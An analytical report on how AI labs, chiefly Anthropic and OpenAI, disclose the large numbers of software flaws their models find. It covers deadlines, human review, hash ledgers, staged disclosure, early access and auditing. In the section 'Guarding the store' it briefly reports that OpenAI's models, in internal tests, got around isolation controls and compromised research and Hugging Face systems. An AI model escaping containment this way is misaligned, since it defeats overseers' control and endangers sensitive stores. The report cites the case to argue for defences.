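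CERT/CC has kept the 45-day limit it adopted in 2000. Anthropic now uses the same limit for less severe flaws and a shorter one for serious flaws. Their publication dates could conflict if Anthropic asks CERT/CC to contact a maintainer who has not replied. Anthropic would ask on about 16 March and publish on 31 March. If CERT/CC counted 45 days from the day it received the report, its publication date would be 30 April, so the two organisations would have to agree on a date before either contacted the maintainer again.

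## How AI labs should report flaws in large numbers

A disclosure deadline starts when the finder reports a flaw, so it doesn't limit how long the finder can wait before reporting it. In the image-library example, the finder waited two days. An AI lab can find flaws much faster than it can report them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found almost 38,000 suspected flaws, and the company had reported about 5,000.

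A lab that uses an AI model to find flaws can hold thousands of unfixed ones in other people's software, and a thief who broke in could take them all. The lab can also send one project more reports than its maintainers could read in a year. It also decides who else gets the model and when, which affects how soon attackers can find the same flaws.

### Human review, labels and patches

Under Anthropic's policy, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review each report of a flaw that an automated system found. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report.

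Human review spares maintainers from false reports, but it is slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls human capacity the bottleneck. In early October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed just over 6,000. By 2 November, it had almost 9,000 more candidates, but its outside security firms had completed fewer than 400 more reviews.

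OpenAI runs a programme called Patch the Planet, in which outside engineers check AI findings and help projects fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week its engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Trail of Bits had cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for this work, which few finders could do.

Whether review is worth the delay depends on how often the model is wrong. The outside firms confirmed about 94% of the Anthropic findings they checked. At that rate, reviewing 100 findings keeps only six false reports from maintainers. If only one finding in five were valid, as in curl's small sample, a perfect reviewer would stop 80. A lab could therefore review every finding for projects where its model often errs and only a sample elsewhere. (This is an inference from the error rates, and neither company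 has proposed it.)

Anthropic also labels reports of flaws that AI found, so that maintainers know other people with similar models may soon find the same flaw. But the Linux kernel project treats any bug found with AI as public, so labeling a report to the project conflicts with Anthropic's embargo. Labels would be more useful if they also included how often repeated searches found the flaw, since a flaw found in every run is more urgent than one found only once.

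A candidate patch saves the maintainer some work, though usually less than a good check of the report does. Proposing the patch in a public repository can expose the flaw, so for serious flaws the lab should send the patch through the same private channel as the report. In OpenAI's process for critical flaws, researchers also use frontier models to look for ways around the patch and for similar flaws nearby. This might have caught the flaws that remained after the React2Shell fix.

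### An agreed pace and an outside coordinator

Before sending many findings to one project, Anthropic tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain. Flaws under active attack are exempt. Pacing reports keeps the maintainers' inbox manageable, but it can also hide a long delay between finding a flaw and reporting it.

Suppose a lab has 60 findings for a project that can fix two a week. If the lab sends two a week, the maintainers can meet every 30-day deadline, but the lab holds the last two flaws for 29 weeks before their deadline starts. If outsiders rediscover 20% of flaws a year, each of those two has about a 12% chance of being rediscovered during the wait. If they rediscover half in 90 days, the chance is 79%.

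A lab should report the most dangerous flaws first and tell the maintainers how many more are waiting. Maintainers who know that 58 more reports are coming might ask for help, or switch off an old feature that contains half of the flaws. The lab should also publish the time from discovery to report, because otherwise its fix times will look shorter than they are.

If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. A coordinator may know another contact or a distributor willing to write the fix. But the coordinator also needs staff and is one more party that could leak the flaw. By 2 November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. If about 315 of those were less than 15 days old, as the average reporting rate suggests, a 15-day rule would have sent more than 1,100 cases to coordinators. Some of those maintainers may have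 fixed the flaw without replying, but there would still be far too many cases to treat as exceptions.

### How a hash proves that a finding existed

Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings without revealing what most of them are. It does this with a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document with the same string.

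Suppose the researcher in the image-library example had used this method:

1. On 5 March the researcher writes a full description of the flaw, calculates its hash and publishes only the hash.
2. On 24 May the researcher publishes the description.
3. Anyone can now calculate the hash of the description. If it matches the one from March, the researcher had written that exact text by then.

The method keeps a flaw secret only if outsiders can't guess the document. If the document contained just a project name and a type of flaw, someone could hash every combination of 10,000 projects and 100 types within seconds and look for a match. Anthropic's documents are much harder to guess because they include the flaw's location in the code, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it (Anthropic, 2026). They also contain a separate hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic can keep that file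 private now and later prove that it had it.

Until Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the other details in stages. It never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Otherwise, it could publish hashes for many doubtful claims and later delete the hashes for those that turned out to be wrong.

The ledger can help settle who found a flaw first, but its dates need independent confirmation. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. A hash proves that a finding existed by a certain day only if someone outside Anthropic saved a copy of the ledger that day. Anthropic could fix this by having an independent timestamping service record each new version.

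A ledger also doesn't prove that the lab has listed everything. On 2 November, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries, including the 5,087 reported findings, so at most 2,262 were unreported. But outside firms had confirmed up to 4,147 findings that had not gone to maintainers, so almost 1,900 of those may be missing from the ledger. Duplicates probably explain part of the gap, because the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

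### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI doesn't commit to a publication date. Under its policy, dated September 2025, it keeps reports private by default and normally publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's consent. It can publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, it can't reach the maintainer, or the maintainer hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence". It can also publish to protect itself, its users or the public, or because a law requires it. It may instead send the details to CISA or to incident response teams in the US and elsewhere.

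OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that OpenAI's models would probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix well. Anthropic also expects many more findings, but it shortened its deadlines because other people's models will find the flaws too.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for flaws that many models can find. An open-ended embargo helps a maintainer who is working hard, but it gives a slow vendor little reason to hurry if OpenAI alone decides what counts as diligence. OpenAI could keep most of its flexibility by setting a default disclosure date and publishing its reasons whenever it allows more time.

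OpenAI sends its reports through a mailing list with restricted access and avoids public bug trackers by default. A member of the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected software and alerts the relevant teams if it does. This check is sensible because a lab that left itself open to a known flaw would endanger everything it stores. It also lets OpenAI protect its own systems while other users wait for a fix, much as the company behind the Zero Day Initiative can protect its customers.

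### The five-stage plan for critical flaws

In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a more detailed process for flaws that affect many products at once. It was based on two months of work on the PHP flaws that developers patched on 21 October. The security company Calif had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update, the security company Wiz independently found both. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

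| Stage | Who joins | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix |
| 2 | Organisations that can protect many users | Adapt the fix to older versions, test workarounds, write firewall rules |
| 3 | Governments | Help coordinate the response |
| 4 | More distributors, hosting providers and operators | Prepare to install the fix |
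| 5 | The public, once the patch is out | Install it, with guidance and continued help |

Which organisations get early notice depends on how many others they can protect, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can keep the flaw secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which could be a working proof of concept or just the traces an attack would leave in network logs. The group reconsiders its timetable if attacks begin, the flaw leaks, a public patch reveals it, or the repair stalls.

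Waiting to tell most organisations about a flaw is a good way to limit leaks. Suppose each organisation has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the flaw on any day. If 220 organisations know for 30 days, the chance of a leak is about 48%. If 20 know for 30 days and the other 200 know only for the last two, the chance is about 10%. Two days may be enough for a hosting provider to test a firewall rule, but a maker of medical scanners would need far longer.

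PHP was a hard first test, because by some estimates it runs on more than 70% of websites. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that the companies almost managed to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, but the process broke down at the end. Many site owners took their sites offline before the release as a precaution. The advance warning let them protect themselves without knowing the details, but it also showed attackers which software to examine.

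The government stage carries a risk that an intelligence service could use early reports for its own attacks, which is also a worry among critics of China's reporting rule. For PHP, the group contacted CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as well as international partners. The Washington Examiner reported in October that the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Nothing published about the PHP case suggests that any agency used the reports for attacks. A lab could reduce the risk by giving government agencies only what they need to defend their own systems.

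The plan also leaves the length of the embargo open. Zorz reports that OpenAI is asking maintainers and others how long disclosure windows should be and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should ever exploit a flaw to patch systems that they own but can no longer administer. The owner's permission removes the clearest objection, but breaking in could still crash the system, and owners would need to be certain that the machine was theirs.

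### Google, Microsoft and Chinese developers

Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, joined Project Zero's 2025 trial of naming the vendor and product soon after reporting a flaw. That year, Google told TechCrunch that a human expert checked the agent's findings before the company reported them. Microsoft uses AI heavily to find flaws in its own products, where it controls both the report and the fix. For outside projects, its pilot with GitHub checked findings before reporting them, which suggests that Microsoft, like Google, treats filtering as the finder's job.

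China limits the sending of unpublished flaws abroad, so a Chinese lab would find it hard to copy some of the American practices. It could probably report a flaw to a foreign maintainer, but it probably couldn't pass the flaw to CERT/CC if the maintainer didn't answer, or warn foreign distributors as OpenAI's second stage requires. This is an inference from the rules, not from any lab's conduct.

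### Anthropic's overdue reports

Anthropic was slow to apply its own 90-day deadline. In June, Garrity counted ten findings in its ledger that had passed the deadline without being published, and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. The ledger had shown the same 27 fixed findings since it launched almost three weeks earlier. Garrity wrote that the next month would show whether the ledger was "a genuine commitment".

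He also criticised the policy itself. One clause promised to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, while another promised to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two clauses can be consistent if "details" and "full technical details" mean different things, but the policy didn't define either term. The new version has shorter periods but is still ambiguous in the same way.

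Anthropic has corrected some of the other problems Garrity found. In June the ledger left out CVE-2026-4747, the one flaw with a CVE number in Anthropic's original announcement, and linked only 14 findings to their CVE entries. By November the dashboard included that flaw and many other identifiers.

On 16 November, Anthropic announced a final 30-day extension for the overdue reports. If it notified all the maintainers concerned that day, the extension ends on 16 December. If any of Garrity's ten findings are still undisclosed by then, they will have been secret for about nine months.

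Anthropic had a reason to be lenient, because publishing a serious flaw in a volunteer's project can hurt users who did nothing wrong. But it let the deadline pass without applying a stated exception to each project and explaining it. The 30-day notice is a fair remedy because it gives everyone a last chance to act.

Anthropic could make the remedy safer by publishing in small batches, starting with flaws that users can avoid by changing a setting. For future reports, the ledger could show how many days late each overdue entry is and give a short reason. Neither detail would reveal the flaw, and outsiders wouldn't have to work out for themselves whether the company was following its policy.

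### Reports that no person has checked

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, sends findings to maintainers as soon as a scan is complete, without human review. Maintainers have to sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the company chooses projects in much the same way as Google's OSS-Fuzz, which looks for flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. It favours established projects that many others depend on, especially those that handle data from strangers.

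Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that the service solves Anthropic's problem, but that how well it works for maintainers depends on how much time they have. That is right, because skipping review moves the work of checking a finding to the maintainer. Anthropic recognises this and aims the service at projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. For a well-staffed project, hearing about a real flaw months earlier may be worth a few false reports. Anthropic also points out that models now find over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym, a research benchmark, up from under 20% at the start of 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how many false reports they would send.

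Anthropic's new deadlines exempt findings that no person has checked, so maintainers do not have to disprove a false claim within 30 days. However, attackers can rediscover a real flaw just as easily whether or not a person has checked it. The exemption also lets a lab avoid its own deadlines by doing less review.

One solution would be to start the 30-day deadline when the maintainer confirms the flaw. If the maintainer hasn't assessed a potentially serious finding after, say, 60 days, the lab would have to review it and start the deadline itself. Maintainers would then get early notice without facing deadlines for false reports, and serious flaws wouldn't stay in the queue indefinitely.

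### Who gets the model first

Anthropic and OpenAI both give their strongest models to selected defenders first, so that the defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes how Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and OpenAI provided GPT-5.5-Cyber through its Daybreak initiative.

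Mosk's comparison of US and Chinese firms suggests that early access helps the companies that get it. Their customers also benefit, but everyone else has to wait, including competitors with similar code.

The selected companies also need enough people to fix the flaws they learn about. TNW (2026) reports that models in Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching couldn't keep pace. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos found. A small hospital couldn't hire that many people, even if Anthropic gave it the model.

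In August, Anthropic announced a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. TNW reports that the grants will support patching, automated scanning and designs that prevent whole classes of flaws. The credits pay for using Claude, which will help draft and test patches, but not for the time maintainers spend deciding whether to accept them.

A lab can also share what a model finds without sharing the model. Anthropic's Claude Security tool now uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' code. Customers receive detailed findings but no direct access to the model, according to SecurityWeek. This makes the model harder to use for attacks while letting many more companies benefit from it.

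Customers with access to a lab's model can find flaws too. Suppose a company uses the model to scan its own product and finds a flaw in an image library the product includes. The company could fix its copy and tell nobody, leaving a hospital that uses the same library exposed. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers flaws that Anthropic discovers, so it apparently wouldn't require the company to report this one. Labs should make reporting such flaws to the original maintainer a condition of access for all customers, including early partners.

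### Should a release wait for fixes?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period when defenders can use new capabilities before they are widely available to attackers. Delaying a model's release extends that window only until another developer releases a similar model. Cheng and colleagues expected this to happen within a year for Mythos Preview.

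A lab can't wait for maintainers to fix every flaw. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by November maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 flaws in widely used software, including 500 that let an outsider take over a server, and maintainers can fix 100 a week. Fixing them all would take almost two years. If a rival releases a similar model after six months, maintainers will have fixed about 2,600.

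But if maintainers start with the 500 most dangerous flaws, they can fix those in only five weeks. Organisations might need another six weeks to install the fixes on most of their machines. A delay of about three months would then remove much of the danger, and each extra month would remove less. The numbers are invented, but the example supports a limited rule. A lab should hold back a model that is much better at building attacks until users have had time to install fixes for the worst flaws it can find, and should set a latest release date in advance.

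The delay harms people outside the early-access group, because independent researchers and small companies can't use the new model to look for flaws, while attackers may steal it or build their own. A rushed release also does harm. Hendrix and Faler link outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies to hurried patching. That explanation is still tentative, but it is a reason to spread the fixes over the waiting period instead of leaving them all to the last week.

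A developer that publishes a model's weights has to be more careful, because it can't withdraw the model or add safeguards for people who have already downloaded it. It can give defenders a head start only before release.

### Guarding the store

A lab needs reproduction steps and proofs of concept to write good reports, but these also make its list of unfixed flaws more valuable to a thief. Anthropic also shares findings with six outside security firms, so an attacker could try to steal them from several places, and Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't cover how findings are stored.

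The lab's own models are another risk. OpenAI says that during internal security tests in 2026, its models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say that the models reached any vulnerability reports. Still, a lab that runs thousands of agents trained to find flaws should assume that some may come across the place where it stores those reports.

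These precautions follow from the risks, though no lab has endorsed them as a set:

- Encrypt each project's findings with a separate key, so that one stolen password doesn't open everything.
- Keep proofs of concept apart from the written reports, on machines that AI agents can't reach.
- Give outside firms only the findings they are currently checking, and have them delete their copies afterwards.
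- Don't build a full exploit if a crash is enough to convince the maintainer.

The most effective precaution may be to hold fewer unreported flaws. Anthropic's models produce far more candidate flaws than people can review, and a candidate does little good if nobody will look at it for two years. The lab could wait to scan a project until reviewers and maintainers are ready for the results, and would probably have a better model by then. But it can't prioritise the worst flaws without scanning widely first. A reasonable compromise is to scan widely for the most dangerous types of flaw and leave the rest until someone can deal with them.

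Outside tests can show whether the defences work. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to test its systems. That should help protect vulnerability reports, among other things, but a company that hires its own testers can decide what they examine and publish.

### Who could audit a lab

An auditor should check who has opened the stored findings, whether anyone used them for something other than defence, and whether the lab reported them on time. The public ledger helps only with the last check. The six firms that work with Anthropic have the necessary skills, but they depend on Anthropic for business. A coordinator such as CERT/CC is more independent and already handles secret reports, though it would need more staff and shouldn't audit cases it took part in.

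State laws offer a possible legal basis. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) counts four states that have passed laws on frontier AI: California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The ten bills it examined would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and, in some states, undergo audits. But the four enacted laws concern catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An audit under them might never cover ordinary vulnerability reports, so lawmakers would probably have to include the store of flaws explicitly.

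The auditor could test whether the ledger was complete without reading every finding. It could pick 60 confirmed findings at random from the lab's internal database, calculate their hashes and look for them in the ledger. If 5% of the findings were missing from the ledger, a sample of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The lab would have to give the auditor access to the whole database, because a lab that chose the sample itself could include only findings that were in the ledger.
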